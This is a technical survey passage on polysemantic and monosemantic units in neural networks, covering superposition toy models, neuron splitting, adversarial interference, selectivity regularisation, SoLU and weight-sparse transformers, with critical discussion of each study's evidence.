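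This comparison only approximates the extra loss at fixed width, L₁(m) − L(m), because the more monosemantic networks still had some polysemantic units. With 1,024 units and 64 inputs, 65 units remained highly polysemantic; with 32 inputs there were 33, and with 128 inputs, 130. Together these units add a small linear correction to every output, which takes about as many units as there are inputs. The experiment shows that a network can have far more monosemantic units without extra loss, but not that it can do without the polysemantic ones.

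Wider layers required much more computation. In both groups of networks, the loss fell as the layer widened until there were more units than features, then levelled off. Each unit has 64 incoming and 512 outgoing weights, so a layer of 1,024 units needs about 590,000 weights, eight times as many as a layer of 128. Jermyn and colleagues tried to save computation by leaving out connections at random, but leaving out even a modest share raised the loss considerably. Fully connected layers did better for the same amount of computation.

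The procedure is also somewhat fragile, because the biases must decay slowly compared with the speed at which the network learns. When the task was to compute absolute values, starting with negative biases worked only with a high learning rate or slower decay. The more monosemantic networks had lower loss on that task, though. The advantage also depends on features being rare. Once about 128 features were active at a time, twice the number of inputs, almost no units were monosemantic.

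### Sharing by accident

Some units become polysemantic even when the network has enough units to give each feature its own. Lecomte and colleagues, in *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, call this incidental polysemanticity. Because the initial weights are random, one unit may happen to respond slightly more than any other to two unrelated features. Training can then strengthen both links. They showed that regularisation, such as a penalty on activations, can cause this, and so can noise in the units.

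Widening a network is a slow way to stop features from sharing units. If each of n features starts out closest to a random one of m units, any two start out closest to the same unit with probability 1/m, so the expected number of such pairs is n(n − 1)/2m. For 512 features and 1,024 units this is about 128 pairs, and getting it below one would take more than 130,000 units. Training separates some of these pairs, because it pushes features apart when their interference raises the loss. But two features that drive a unit in opposite directions and never occur together can share it without loss, as in the two-feature example, so training does not push them apart.

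Separating such a pair needn't raise the loss either, because the network has free units. In superposition, by contrast, giving a feature its own unit means taking that unit away from other features. Lecomte and colleagues called for measuring the trade-off between performance and polysemanticity in larger trained networks to establish how much of the sharing is avoidable.

### More units with the same number of weights

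Kong, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of extra width alone in *Expand Neurons, Not Parameters* by adding units while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed.

In the main example, a network receives 32 on/off inputs in eight groups of four, called clauses. It should answer yes if at least one clause has all four inputs on. Half the examples have the answer yes, so guessing gives 50% accuracy. Each clause counts as a feature, and one unit can detect it by computing ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ − 3), which is above zero only if all four inputs are on. If a unit instead adds up the eight inputs of two clauses and uses the same threshold, it also gives false alarms, for example when two inputs of each clause are on.

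The procedure has four steps:

1. Train an ordinary network with eight units, each connected to all 32 inputs. It has 256 incoming weights.
2. Replace each unit with two copies and divide its incoming weights between them, so that each copy receives about half the inputs. There are now 16 units but still 256 incoming weights.
3. Give both copies the original unit's bias and outgoing weight. This adds eight outgoing weights, so remove the smallest weights in the network until the total is back where it started.
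4. Train the new network further, and train the original one for equally long as a comparison.

The original network reached 78.7% accuracy. Accuracy rose to 99.4% when the split kept the inputs of each clause together, and to 88.7% when the split was random.

Random splits help because they rarely leave one unit with all the inputs of two different clauses. Kong and colleagues estimate that halving each unit's inputs and doubling the number of units makes this about 128 times less common in a large network. But a random split can also separate the inputs of a single clause. If eight units are split into random halves, a given clause has only a 57% chance of keeping all its inputs together in at least one of the sixteen new units. This may be why random splits gained less. Differences in overlap can't be the whole reason, because both kinds of split raised the total feature capacity by nearly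 the same amount, from 3.9 to about 7.

The gain was largest when there were many clauses per unit, though with eight units it stopped growing at about 16 clauses. It usually shrank as the original network got wider, and Kong and colleagues found the same decline on images. In the table, the FashionMNIST networks received raw pixels, while the others received descriptions of the images from CLIP, an existing image model.

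| Image task | Units before splitting | Accuracy, unsplit | Accuracy, random split |
|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST, 10 kinds of clothing | 3 | 63.5% | 79.8% |
| | 10 | 85.2% | 86.1% |
| CIFAR-100, 100 kinds of object | 4 | 32.7% | 51.3% |
| | 128 | 79.2% | 79.3% |
| ImageNet, 100 classes | 3 | 38.5% | 60.3% |
| | 16 | 88.6% | 89.2% |
| ImageNet, 1,000 classes, five layers | 6 | 13.0% | 13.9% |
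| | 16 | 46.9% | 47.0% |

Nobody has a list of features for these images, so Kong and colleagues guessed groups of related inputs from the trained weights. Splits based on these groups did no better than random ones, so the large advantage of knowing the clauses did not extend to these images.

Kong and colleagues argue that the method's benefit depends on the number of features per unit, though the shrinking gains could also mean that it only helps very small networks. They tested their explanation by changing the number of CIFAR-100 classes. In a network with 25 units, a random split raised accuracy by 0.15 percentage points with 40 classes and by 0.9 with 100. A large network with enough features might therefore still benefit, but they have not tried the method on transformers. On images they measured accuracy and how much the units' weights overlapped, neither of which shows that any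 unit stands for one concept.

How the weights are divided also matters. As a control, Kong and colleagues gave each copy a random set of inputs that could overlap with another copy's. These networks had the same number of units and weights, but they generally did worse than those with separate sets, and with many copies per unit they did worse than the original network. This may help explain why random thinning failed for Jermyn and colleagues. Thinning probably also did more harm in their task because each feature was spread over all 64 inputs, while a clause depends on only four.

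A network widened with extra units stores the same number of nonzero weights but more activations, and it saves computation only if the chip can skip the zeros. Some chips can do this when two of every four neighbouring weights are zero. In a CIFAR-100 network with eight units, splits that followed this pattern raised accuracy from 53.9% to 61.7%, almost as much as unrestricted random splits, which reached 61.9%.

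### Resistance to adversarial attacks

Overlap between features can make a network more vulnerable to adversarial attacks, which average loss does not measure. An adversarial attack is a small change to an input, chosen to make a network fail. If features overlap, an attacker can distort the reading of one feature by slightly changing many others. Elhage and colleagues allowed changes of up to 10% of the average input's length and measured the damage from the worst one. As superposition formed, vulnerability rose to more than three times that of a network without it, closely following the number of features per dimension.

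A small classifier shows how such an attack works. Suppose it must output whichever of four classes has the most evidence, but stores the evidence in two dimensions. Classes 1 and 2 point in opposite directions along one axis, and classes 3 and 4 along the other. With evidence of 1.0 for class 1, 0.8 for class 3 and none for the others, the readings for classes 1 and 3 match their evidence, and the network correctly outputs class 1. Adding 0.3 to the evidence for class 2 lowers the reading for class 1 to 0.7, so the network outputs class 3, although class 1 still has the most evidence. With four dimensions at right angles, every reading equals the evidence for its class, so changing the output requires changing which class has the most evidence.

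Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, trained networks on a task of this kind. Because they knew the rule, they could recompute the right answer after each attack and count the attack as successful only if it changed the network's answer but not the correct one. When the layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, none of 1,000 attacks succeeded at any strength they tried. When they kept the number of dimensions fixed and added classes, accuracy under attack fell steadily. The directions of the successful attacks were close to those predicted from the overlaps, with a cosine similarity between 0.92 and 0.97, where 1 means the same direction.

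This protection comes from removing interference and doesn't require monosemantic units. Stevinson and colleagues prove that rotating all the directions in the layer together leaves the best attacks unchanged. So a network whose features are at right angles but each spread across several units is just as safe from these attacks as one with a unit for each feature.

Attacks on image classifiers also followed the overlaps between classes, most clearly in narrow layers. For a classifier of ten kinds of image, the correlation between the predicted and actual pattern of an attack was 0.89 when the last layer had two dimensions and 0.16 when it had ten. But attacks still succeeded with ten dimensions, so giving each class its own dimension does not make an image classifier safe. Stevinson and colleagues say that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable but is not necessary.

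Making a network robust to adversarial attacks can in turn reduce superposition. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) trained networks with 100 features and 20 dimensions on a mixture of normal and attacked inputs. These networks were more robust than networks trained normally but represented fewer features per dimension. Vulnerability did not depend only on the amount of superposition. It dipped when features formed opposite pairs, probably because each feature then has only one other to interfere with it. In earlier attempts by Elhage and colleagues, training on attacks removed superposition completely only when the attacks were as large as 80% of the input's length.

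Gorton and Lewis could not directly set the amount of superposition in ResNet18, a standard image classifier, so they could test only whether robustness affects superposition. Sparse autoencoders reconstructed the activations of the more robust versions with less error, which is indirect evidence of less superposition.

### When the features are unknown

When the features are known, as in the absolute-value task, researchers can work out which ones a monosemantic network would drop and how much worse it would perform. In a network trained on text or photographs, they usually have to estimate the features from activations or weights, as Shi and colleagues point out. A unit that looks polysemantic may then be in superposition, represent several features by accident, or lie at an angle to the features, and making it monosemantic would affect performance differently in each case.

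The results also depend on assumptions built into the toy tasks. Most of the tasks train the network to reproduce every feature, so every missing feature raises the loss. A network trained to predict a label or the next word may not need most of the features in its input. The toy features are also usually independent, unlike real ones. When Elhage and colleagues made features occur together, the networks tended to place them at right angles if there was room, and otherwise placed them side by side or merged them into one. A unit for a merged pair would respond to two features on the researchers' list, but someone who had only ever seen the two together might reasonably call them one concept.

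Elhage and colleagues thought the shift from monosemantic to polysemantic units was likely to generalise, but were much less sure about the geometric arrangements they found. The later layers of InceptionV1, an image classifier, contain more polysemantic units, and the features there are probably rarer. Units in the first layers of language models are often extremely polysemantic, perhaps because they distinguish rare cases such as the word "die" in English, German and Dutch. Both patterns fit the toy networks, but they were already known, so they are weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be.

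## Training networks for or against selective units

The features of a real network are unknown, so researchers who want to push it towards or away from single-concept units need a proxy for monosemanticity that they can compute during training. They have used different proxies, which is one reason they disagree about whether selective units help or harm a network.

### Rewarding and penalising class selectivity

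In *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) trained image classifiers while rewarding or penalising units for responding to a single output class, such as "cat". Most earlier studies had switched off selective units in networks that were already trained. This method shows only the effect of removing a unit that the network has learned to rely on, and other units with the same function can hide even this effect.

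Their measure compares a unit's average response to its favourite class, a, with its average response to all other classes, b:

s = (a − b)/(a + b).

A unit that responds equally to every class scores 0, and one that responds to a single class scores 1. (In these networks a unit is a detector applied at every position in the image, and a and b are averages over positions.) Leavitt and Morcos averaged the index over the units of each layer and then over the layers to get a single number S, and trained the network to minimise

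classification loss − αS.

A positive α rewards selectivity, and a negative α penalises it. They left out the output layer, whose units have to be class-selective.

Ordinary training does not produce anything close to one class per unit. In ResNet18 the mean selectivity index was 0.35, and a unit with that index responds about twice as strongly to its top class as to the others. The table shows the effect of penalising selectivity in Leavitt and Morcos's experiments, averaged over 20 training runs per setting. Tiny ImageNet has 200 classes and CIFAR-10 has ten.

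| Network and images | Ordinary selectivity | Reduced to | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | 0.35 | 0.22 | +2.0 points |
| | | 0.12 | none detectable |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | 0.22 | about 0.09 | none |
| | | about 0.01 | about −2 points |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 0.35 | about 0.07 | −0.5 points |
| | | 0.03 | about −1 point |

The best ResNet18 networks reached 53.60% accuracy, compared with 51.57% with ordinary training. The other two networks never improved, but they could lose most of their selectivity with little or no drop in accuracy.

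Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy in all three networks, even at the weakest setting. ResNet20 had lost 5 points by α = 0.7, and ResNet18's accuracy fell to about 25% at α = 5.

The collapse at α = 5 is less informative than it looks. A network that guesses among 200 classes has a classification loss of about 5.3, the natural logarithm of 200. At α = 5, raising S from 0 to 1 therefore reduces the total loss almost as much as going from guessing to perfect classification. Rewarding almost any property that strongly would lower accuracy. Weaker settings provide better evidence, as does comparing values of α with equal size and opposite signs. ResNet18 was 6 points more accurate at α = −2 than at α = 2.

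### Rotated selectivity and dead units

A network could satisfy the penalty without losing any selectivity by rotating its features, as in the earlier example of French text and computer code. A weighted sum of units would then still respond to a single class.

Leavitt and Morcos tested in two ways whether the penalty had only rotated the features. They first compared networks using canonical correlation analysis, which ignores rotations. If the penalty only rotated the features, penalised networks should differ from ordinary ones no more than from one another. They differed more at every penalty strength except the weakest one in ResNet18. Leavitt and Morcos then searched each layer for the rotation that made its axes as class-selective as possible. The best rotation recovered less selectivity as the penalty grew, so most of the network had really become less selective.

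The exception was the last two convolutional layers, where the best rotation recovered about the same selectivity whatever the penalty. The selectivity may well have remained in these layers, spread across combinations of units. That would make sense, because the output layer relies on them to determine the class.

Leavitt and Morcos tested whether dead units caused the harm from rewarding selectivity. A ReLU unit that outputs zero for every training input receives no gradient and stays dead, and ResNet20 had more dead units when they rewarded selectivity more strongly. When they replaced ReLU with a version that lets a fraction of negative values through, no units died, but accuracy still collapsed.

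A unit can also get a perfect index by responding weakly to a few images of cats and to nothing else. But at α = 0.7, most units in ResNet20 still responded to over 80% of images, and the network had already lost 5 points. ResNet18 had hardly any dead units, and few of its units were inactive on most images until α reached 10.

### Classes and concepts

These checks support the conclusion that pushing units towards single classes harms these networks. They don't show that making units monosemantic would also harm them, because a class is only one kind of concept.

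Four of the ten classes in CIFAR-10 are cats, dogs, deer and horses. Suppose one unit detects fur, and responds with 1 to those four classes and 0 to the rest. Its response to its top class is a = 1 and its mean response to the other nine is b = 1/3, so its index is 0.5. A second unit that responds with 1 to cats and trucks and 0 to everything else has b = 1/9 and an index of 0.8. The second unit is a standard example of polysemanticity, yet it scores higher than a clean detector for fur. With 200 classes, a unit that responds with 1 to two unrelated classes and 0 to the rest scores 0.99.

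Rewarding the index can therefore make a network replace units for shared concepts with units for one or two classes. This should be especially harmful in early layers, which detect edges and textures that occur in many classes. Accuracy did fall immediately when Leavitt and Morcos applied the reward to only the first three layers, but also when they applied it to only the last three, where class detectors ought to be useful. The loss of shared features can't easily explain the drop from the last three layers, which is the strongest reason to think that selectivity itself lowers accuracy.

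The penalty has the same ambiguity. A network with almost no class selectivity might have many units for concepts such as fur, wheels and sky, or no readable units at all. Leavitt and Morcos acknowledge that a unit with some information about many classes gets a low selectivity index. Their experiment tests only one list of concepts, the output classes, and another list could give a different result, as with the coloured shapes.

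### The first epoch of training

Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, investigated why networks learn class-selective units if they can do without them. They tracked selectivity in ResNet-50, a larger classifier, as it trained on ImageNet. Selectivity rose sharply within the first few thousand batches of images. It then fell in the early and middle layers over the next three to five epochs (passes through the training data), but stayed high in the last layers.

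They then penalised selectivity in the early and middle layers, using α = −20. Networks penalised from the start were clearly less accurate and did not catch up within 60 epochs. Networks that trained normally for even one epoch before the penalty began did almost as well as ordinary ones. Networks penalised only in the first four epochs recovered by about epoch 20.

Leavitt and Morcos had found that much weaker penalties could do serious damage. They had applied theirs from the start of training and to the last layers as well, so some of the damage may have come from disrupting the first epoch.

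Ranadive and colleagues suggest that selective units provide a crude shortcut. Early in training, the network's layers behave almost linearly and represent images in similar ways, so later layers can directly use class information from earlier ones. The similarities the researchers measured between layers fit this idea, but don't establish that training succeeds because of the shortcut.

Rewarding extra class selectivity during the first four epochs, or only the first, did not help either. Accuracy fell each time, with α between 1 and 20. An early burst of class selectivity seems to be useful, but ordinary training already produces about the right amount.

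### Should language models have fewer monosemantic neurons?

Wang, Di and colleagues (2023), in *Learning from Emergence*, proposed that large models perform well partly because they have fewer monosemantic neurons. They switched off neurons for French in three models from Pythia, a family of open language models. The loss on French text rose less in the larger models. This could mean that larger models rely less on monosemantic neurons, but they might also have several neurons for French, so losing one matters less.

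To test the idea, they needed a way to find monosemantic neurons during training without concept labels. They scored a neuron's response z to an input by how unusual it is for that neuron:

φ = (z − mean)²/variance.

They then discouraged the highest-scoring neurons. Suppose a neuron averages 1 but reaches 7 for cats. The method passes the average, 1, to the later layers, which must then recognise cats without this neuron. Ordinary training would push the neuron's output higher, for example to 8, but the method reverses the sign of the gradient, so the output falls to 6. After training, they remove the mechanism and the network runs normally.

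Wang and colleagues applied it while fine-tuning existing models and compared the results with normal fine-tuning. BERT's average on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, rose from 79.6 to 80.2, or to 80.5 with tuned settings. More than two fifths of the larger gain came from one test, which measures how well a model judges whether sentences are grammatical. Three sizes of the Swin image classifier gained between 0.1 and 0.3 points on ImageNet. In a rainfall-forecasting model, one error measure fell by 0.5% and another by 3.8%, but almost all of that improvement depended on tuning.

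Their control experiments cast doubt on the explanation. When they replaced the neuron's value but did not reverse the gradient, φ rose slightly at each update in the largest Swin model, though they wanted it to fall. Yet this version improved the two smaller Swin models by 0.1 and 0.2 points, almost as much as the full method with the same settings. It also raised BERT's average slightly, to 79.8. Much of the benefit may therefore come from training later layers to work without one of their inputs, whether or not the network becomes less monosemantic.

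They expected larger gains from using the method in pretraining, when a model first learns from a large body of data, but had tested this only on the rainfall model. *Learning Towards Emergence* (2025) tried it on Pythia models with 70 million, 410 million and 2.8 billion parameters, for a tenth of the usual number of training steps. The original method lowered accuracy. A revised version raised it by an average of about 2% in relative terms, so a score of 40% would rise to 40.8%. Accuracy mostly fell on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. In one setting the revised method did no better than dropout, a standard technique that switches off random units during training. This also suggests the benefit doesn't depend on which neurons the method suppresses.

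Yan, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *Encourage or Inhibit Monosemanticity?*, argue for the opposite policy, encouraging monosemanticity. They first dispute the claim that monosemanticity declines as models grow. By a measure based on each neuron's bias and input weights, Pythia's 410-million-parameter model is more monosemantic than its 6.9-billion one, but the 1-billion model is less monosemantic than the 1.4-billion one. The GPT-2 family shows no consistent trend either.

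They then studied direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. DPO raised their measures of monosemanticity, mainly in the earlier layers of GPT-2, so they added a penalty to raise them further. The penalty pushes a layer's activations for different inputs to be as dissimilar as possible. In each of three tests, GPT-3.5 judged whether the answers met a criterion. The table gives the percentage that did, first with DPO alone and then with the penalty added.

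| Model | Toxicity | Reframing negative thoughts | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 44.0 → 56.0 | 45.6 → 53.3 | 11.1 → 22.2 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 30.0 → 43.0 | 69.5 → 75.8 | 68.0 → 74.0 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 56.0 → 57.0 | 78.3 → 84.2 | 13.3 → 17.8 |

These gains are much larger than those from inhibiting neurons, but they come from small datasets and a single automated judge. They also depended heavily on which layer received the penalty. An L1 penalty on activations, which also encourages sparsity, usually helped less and sometimes did worse than plain DPO.

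### Whether both sides measure the same thing

The two sides reach opposite recommendations, but they measure different properties, and neither property is monosemanticity.

Wang and colleagues' score mainly measures how rarely a neuron is active. For a neuron that is either on or off, and on for a fraction p of inputs, the score when it is on is (1 − p)/p. A neuron for a single concept that occurs in 20% of inputs scores 4. A neuron that responds to two unrelated concepts, each in a separate 1% of inputs, scores 49. The method would suppress the second neuron first, even though it is the polysemantic one.

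Yan and colleagues' penalty depends only on the angles between whole activation vectors. Rotating a layer's activations doesn't change those angles, so the penalty is the same whether French text and computer code each have their own unit or both share two. The penalty can also work against single-concept units. If a layer has a unit for French, any two French sentences both activate it, and the penalty pushes their activation vectors apart.

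They also report that activations varied more from unit to unit after training with the penalty, which would be consistent with activity being concentrated in fewer units. This measure depends on the axes, but it would also rise if all the activations became larger.

Another problem with their measure for GPT-2 is that it treats a strongly negative bias as a sign that many features are crowded together. In the toy networks of Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger, however, the monosemantic units were the ones with negative biases, because they had to filter out interference. Features can be crowded together in a layer's input even when each unit in that layer represents only one.

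Both sets of results can therefore be correct. Making a model work without its most unusual activations may improve it slightly, and making its activations more varied may help it learn from a small set of preferences. Yan and colleagues attribute their gains partly to reduced overfitting, since the penalty slowed the decline later in DPO training. Settling the original question would require changing how many concepts each neuron responds to, confirming the change with labelled concepts, and comparing the result with ordinary regularisation of similar strength.

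### Better accuracy with noisy data

The best evidence for a benefit comes from training and testing on imperfect data. In *Beyond Interpretability*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) started with a ResNet-18 trained by contrastive learning, which uses no labels and teaches a network to give similar features to altered versions of the same picture. As a baseline, they froze this network and trained a linear classifier on its features.

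They compared it with two alternatives. In one, they passed the features through a ReLU during contrastive training, which makes most of them zero for any given image. In the other, they kept the ordinary network and trained the classifier on the latents of a sparse autoencoder. They then replaced some of the classifier's training labels with random wrong ones and tested it on correctly labelled images.

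| Images | Wrong labels | Ordinary features | Autoencoder latents | Non-negative features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-100 | none | 66.8% | 66.1% | 66.8% |
| | 60% | 54.9% | 58.6% | 60.8% |
| | 90% | 34.5% | 45.7% | 48.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | none | 54.6% | 54.5% | 52.8% |
| | 60% | 49.5% | 50.6% | 51.5% |
| | 90% | 35.4% | 38.0% | 45.0% |

A network can still learn something when 90% of the labels are wrong, because the correct label is about eleven times as common as any particular wrong one. The alternatives matched the baseline or were up to 1.8 points worse when the labels were correct, but were far better when many labels were wrong.

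The gains were smaller when the noise was in the test images. With strong random noise, accuracy on ImageNet-100 was 28.9% for ordinary features, 30.7% for autoencoder latents and 33.3% for non-negative features. The order was the same on sketches, stylised pictures and corrupted photographs, where non-negative features beat ordinary ones by about two points.

It is less clear that monosemanticity is responsible. Zhang and colleagues measured it by the share of a unit's activating images that come from its most common class. The baseline scored 1%, the same as a unit that is active for every image in a dataset of 100 equally common classes. On ImageNet-100, the non-negative features scored 12.3% and the autoencoder latents 7.2%. Even for a typical non-negative feature, about seven of every eight activating images came from outside its main class. Such a unit might stand for a broader concept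 like fur, but the measure can't distinguish that from a mixture of unrelated classes.

Both alternatives also made the features sparser, which may make it harder for a classifier to memorise wrong labels. A fine-tuning experiment gives some support for this, because adding the ReLU had the effects that would be expected from a method that reduces overfitting. With a tenth of the ImageNet-100 training images, it lowered accuracy on the training images from 88.5% to 83.6% but raised accuracy on new images from 49.2% to 52.9%. With all the training images, it raised accuracy on new images by only half a point.

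Zhang and colleagues have some evidence for a link with selectivity. After training with 90% wrong labels, the classifier did better on images whose most active feature was more class-consistent. In their toy network, single-feature units did worse than shared ones on clean data but better on noisy data. However, a feature tied closely to one class makes that class easier to predict, so the first result doesn't separate selectivity from how informative a feature is about the label.

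They also fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat with a method that makes its updates sparser. On film reviews, accuracy was 94.8%, compared with 92.8% for ordinary fine-tuning, and an automated measure of harmful answers was 3.5 instead of 7.9. On general instructions, the harm score was nearly the same, at 6.04 instead of 6.12. In these tests they measured only the share of activations that were zero. Sparse activations need not mean anything individually, and Földiák's random codes are an example of this.

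The results on noisy images are hard to reconcile with the earlier work on class selectivity. According to Ranadive and colleagues, a follow-up by Leavitt and Morcos found that promoting class selectivity made networks more robust to adversarial attacks, while reducing it made them more robust to natural changes in images. Zhang and colleagues, however, found that more class-consistent features were more robust to natural changes. The networks differ in training and sparsity as well as in selectivity, so these experiments don't show which difference matters.

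### Rewarding units whose images look alike

Training can also reward single-concept units without tying them to output classes. Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues score each unit by how similar the images that activate it are. A separate, frozen image model measures the similarity of each pair of images, and the score is the average of these similarities, with more weight on pairs that activate the unit strongly.

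Suppose a unit has activation 1 for two pictures of polar bears and 0.2 for a picture of food. The bears have a similarity of 0.9 to each other, and each has a similarity of 0.1 to the food. The pair of bears has weight 1 and each mixed pair has weight 0.2, so the score is

(0.9 + 0.02 + 0.02)/(1 + 0.2 + 0.2) = 0.67.

If the unit did not respond to the food, its score would be 0.9. MonoLoss, the penalty based on this score, is 1 minus the average score of the active units in a batch.

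Running totals over single images give the same number as comparing every pair of images, and they are faster to compute. When Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder, the penalty increased the time per epoch by about 4% with this shortcut and more than 150-fold without it.

They added the penalty while fine-tuning two pretrained image models, ResNet-50 and CLIP-ViT-B/32. Accuracy on ImageNet was up to 0.6% higher than after fine-tuning without it, and they also report gains on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Part of these gains may come from the frozen model, because it gives the network extra information about which images are alike. A fair control would supply the same information without rewarding coherent units.

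Even a small gain contrasts with the losses that Leavitt and Morcos found at every strength. One likely reason is that pictures of different furry animals resemble one another, so a unit for fur can score well on this measure with only moderate class selectivity. Timing may also matter, because interfering with selectivity did the most damage in ResNet-50 during the first epoch, and fine-tuning starts much later, from a trained network.

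## Language models built to have single-concept neurons

Researchers have also redesigned language models so that ordinary training on text favours single-concept neurons. The researchers don't specify the concepts, as they do when they train models on concept labels. The designs change how a layer computes its activations, remove most connections between neurons, or run only a few neurons at a time.

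All of these models are versions of the transformer, which splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words). Attention layers move information from one token to another, and feedforward layers, which contain the neurons, process each token separately.

### Softmax linear units

A few months before *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, replaced the activation function in the feedforward layers. Many transformers use GeLU, a smooth relative of ReLU that is close to x · sigmoid(1.7x), where the sigmoid turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Each neuron's output then depends only on its own input. The softmax linear unit, or SoLU, uses a softmax instead:

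SoLU(x) = x · softmax(x).

The softmax takes the exponential of each entry and divides it by the sum of all the exponentials, so a large input to one neuron reduces the outputs of all the others. In a layer of four neurons,

SoLU(4, 0, 0, 0) ≈ (3.8, 0, 0, 0)

SoLU(1, 1, 1, 1) = (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25).

Under SoLU, a feature with its own neuron keeps nearly all its strength, while one spread over four neurons loses three quarters of it. Training should therefore move important features onto single neurons. But SoLU also weakens features with their own neurons when they are active together. An input of (4, 1, 4, 1) gives about (1.9, 0, 1.9, 0), so the two strong features each lose about half their strength even though they share no neuron.

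With SoLU alone, neurons seemed much easier to interpret, but models performed only as well as ordinary models 30 to 50% smaller, and larger models lost more performance. By that estimate, a SoLU model would have to be about 1.4 to 2 times as large as an ordinary model to match its performance.

Elhage and colleagues recovered the performance by following the SoLU with a LayerNorm, a standard operation that rescales a layer's activations. They trained models with up to 64 layers and 50 billion parameters, and each performed like an ordinary model 0.95 to 1.05 times its size. Training slowed by less than 1%. The SoLU models seemed better at arithmetic and worse at trivia questions, with no consistent trend across the other tests.

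To count readable neurons, members of the team read passages that strongly activated each neuron, without knowing which model the neuron came from. They had one to two minutes to find a single rule that explained at least 80% of the strongest responses. In models with 1 to 40 layers, they found one for about 35% of ordinary neurons and 60% of SoLU neurons. In the 64-layer model, the figures were 33% and 42%. They examined 60 neurons from each model, so the 64-layer difference is about five neurons and could be due to chance. Neurons in a model that large may also stand for more sophisticated concepts that take longer to recognise.

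Some of the improvement came from the extra LayerNorm. A 16-layer model with the LayerNorm but without SoLU scored about halfway between the ordinary model and the SoLU model.

Larger models also had neurons for narrower concepts. A small model had one neuron for hexadecimal numbers, while a larger one had neurons for particular characters in them, such as a 3. Adding neurons therefore doesn't necessarily separate concepts that previously had to share a neuron.

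### How LayerNorm can bring features back

LayerNorm subtracts the layer's mean activation from each entry and divides the result by the standard deviation. If all the activations shrink by the same factor, the output stays the same, so LayerNorm can undo much of the shrinking that SoLU applies to a feature spread across many neurons.

In an example layer of eight neurons, feature A gives neuron 5 an input of 4, and feature B gives neurons 1 to 4 an input of 1 each. The table shows the activations before and after the LayerNorm.

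| Active features | Stage | Neurons 1–4 | Neuron 5 | Neurons 6–8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | after SoLU | 0 | 3.55 | 0 |
| | after LayerNorm | −0.38 | 2.65 | −0.38 |
| B | after SoLU | 0.18 | 0 | 0 |
| | after LayerNorm | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| A and B | after SoLU | 0.04 | 3.19 | 0 |
| | after LayerNorm | −0.36 | 2.65 | −0.40 |

When B is active alone, SoLU reduces it to four small values that a researcher could easily overlook. LayerNorm then rescales the activation vector to the same length as for A, so later layers receive B at full strength. When A and B are both active, B almost disappears, because neurons 1 to 4 exceed the idle neurons by only 0.04, compared with 2 when B is alone. A model can therefore keep features spread across several neurons as long as they rarely occur with a strong single-neuron feature.

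Elhage and colleagues suspected that their models did this, and looked for signs of it in a neuron that responds to "left" and "right", especially as descriptions of body parts. One of them sorted about a thousand examples by whether they fitted this pattern. Among weak activations, unrelated examples were much more common after the LayerNorm than before it. The check was informal and not blinded.

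They counted readable neurons using the activations before the LayerNorm, where spread-out features are hardest to see. They later became more pessimistic about the count because it considered only strong activations. A neuron can respond strongly to one concept and weakly to many others, as some units in the toy networks did. After further experiments, they doubted that a neuron with coherent strong activations is usually monosemantic overall, especially in a model designed to favour such activations.

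The LayerNorm may therefore have hidden the performance loss from single-concept neurons by allowing superposition again. If so, the loss of 30 to 50% is a better estimate than the near-zero loss of the final models. It is still a rough estimate, because LayerNorm also corrects the scale of activations, which SoLU reduces even for features with their own neurons. Elhage and colleagues originally added LayerNorm to correct that scale. The blind test left out models with SoLU alone, so nobody knows how many readable neurons those models have.

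### Removing most of the connections

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, concludes from SoLU that constraining individual layers may not remove a network's incentive to use superposition. It gives this as a reason to constrain the whole network, for example by making most of its weights zero.

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) did this at OpenAI with small models trained on Python code, in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. The layers of a transformer communicate through the residual stream, a list of numbers for each token that every layer reads from and adds to. Each position in the list is a channel. A neuron connected to only a few channels cannot easily read a concept spread over many of them, which discourages the model from spreading concepts out.

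After every training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They started with all weights allowed and gradually reduced the number, usually over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 remained. They also kept only about a quarter of the activations at most points in the network. This helped a little, but much sparser activations gave a worse combination of performance and readability.

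To measure readability, they wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model chooses between two continuations of a piece of code. For each task they searched for the smallest circuit, or set of neurons and channels, that could still do the task when everything else was fixed at its average value, and they counted its connections. At the same overall loss, circuits in weight-sparse models had about a sixteenth as many connections as those in ordinary models. Removing only the circuit from a sparse model severely damaged its performance on the task, so the model was using it.

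Part of this difference arises because they measure circuit size by counting connections. If ten neurons each read from the same ten channels in an ordinary model, there are a hundred connections, while in a sparse model most of those weights are zero. Having fewer connections makes a circuit easier to follow, but it doesn't show that each neuron stands for one concept.

### A circuit that closes quotation marks

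In Python, a string that opens with a single quotation mark must close with one, and the same holds for double marks. Gao and colleagues found a circuit of 12 nodes and nine connections that does this almost perfectly. (A node here is a neuron, an attention channel, or a point at which a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream.) It works in three steps:

1. Two neurons in the first feedforward layer respond to the opening mark. One is positive for both kinds of mark. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
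2. At the end of the string, an attention layer uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal from there.
3. If the copied value is positive, the model predicts a double mark, and if it is negative, a single mark.

The second neuron works like the shared unit in the two-feature example, except that its features are never active together, because a token cannot contain both kinds of opening mark. One could say that the neuron stands for a single variable, the type of quotation mark, or that it represents two concepts without interference.

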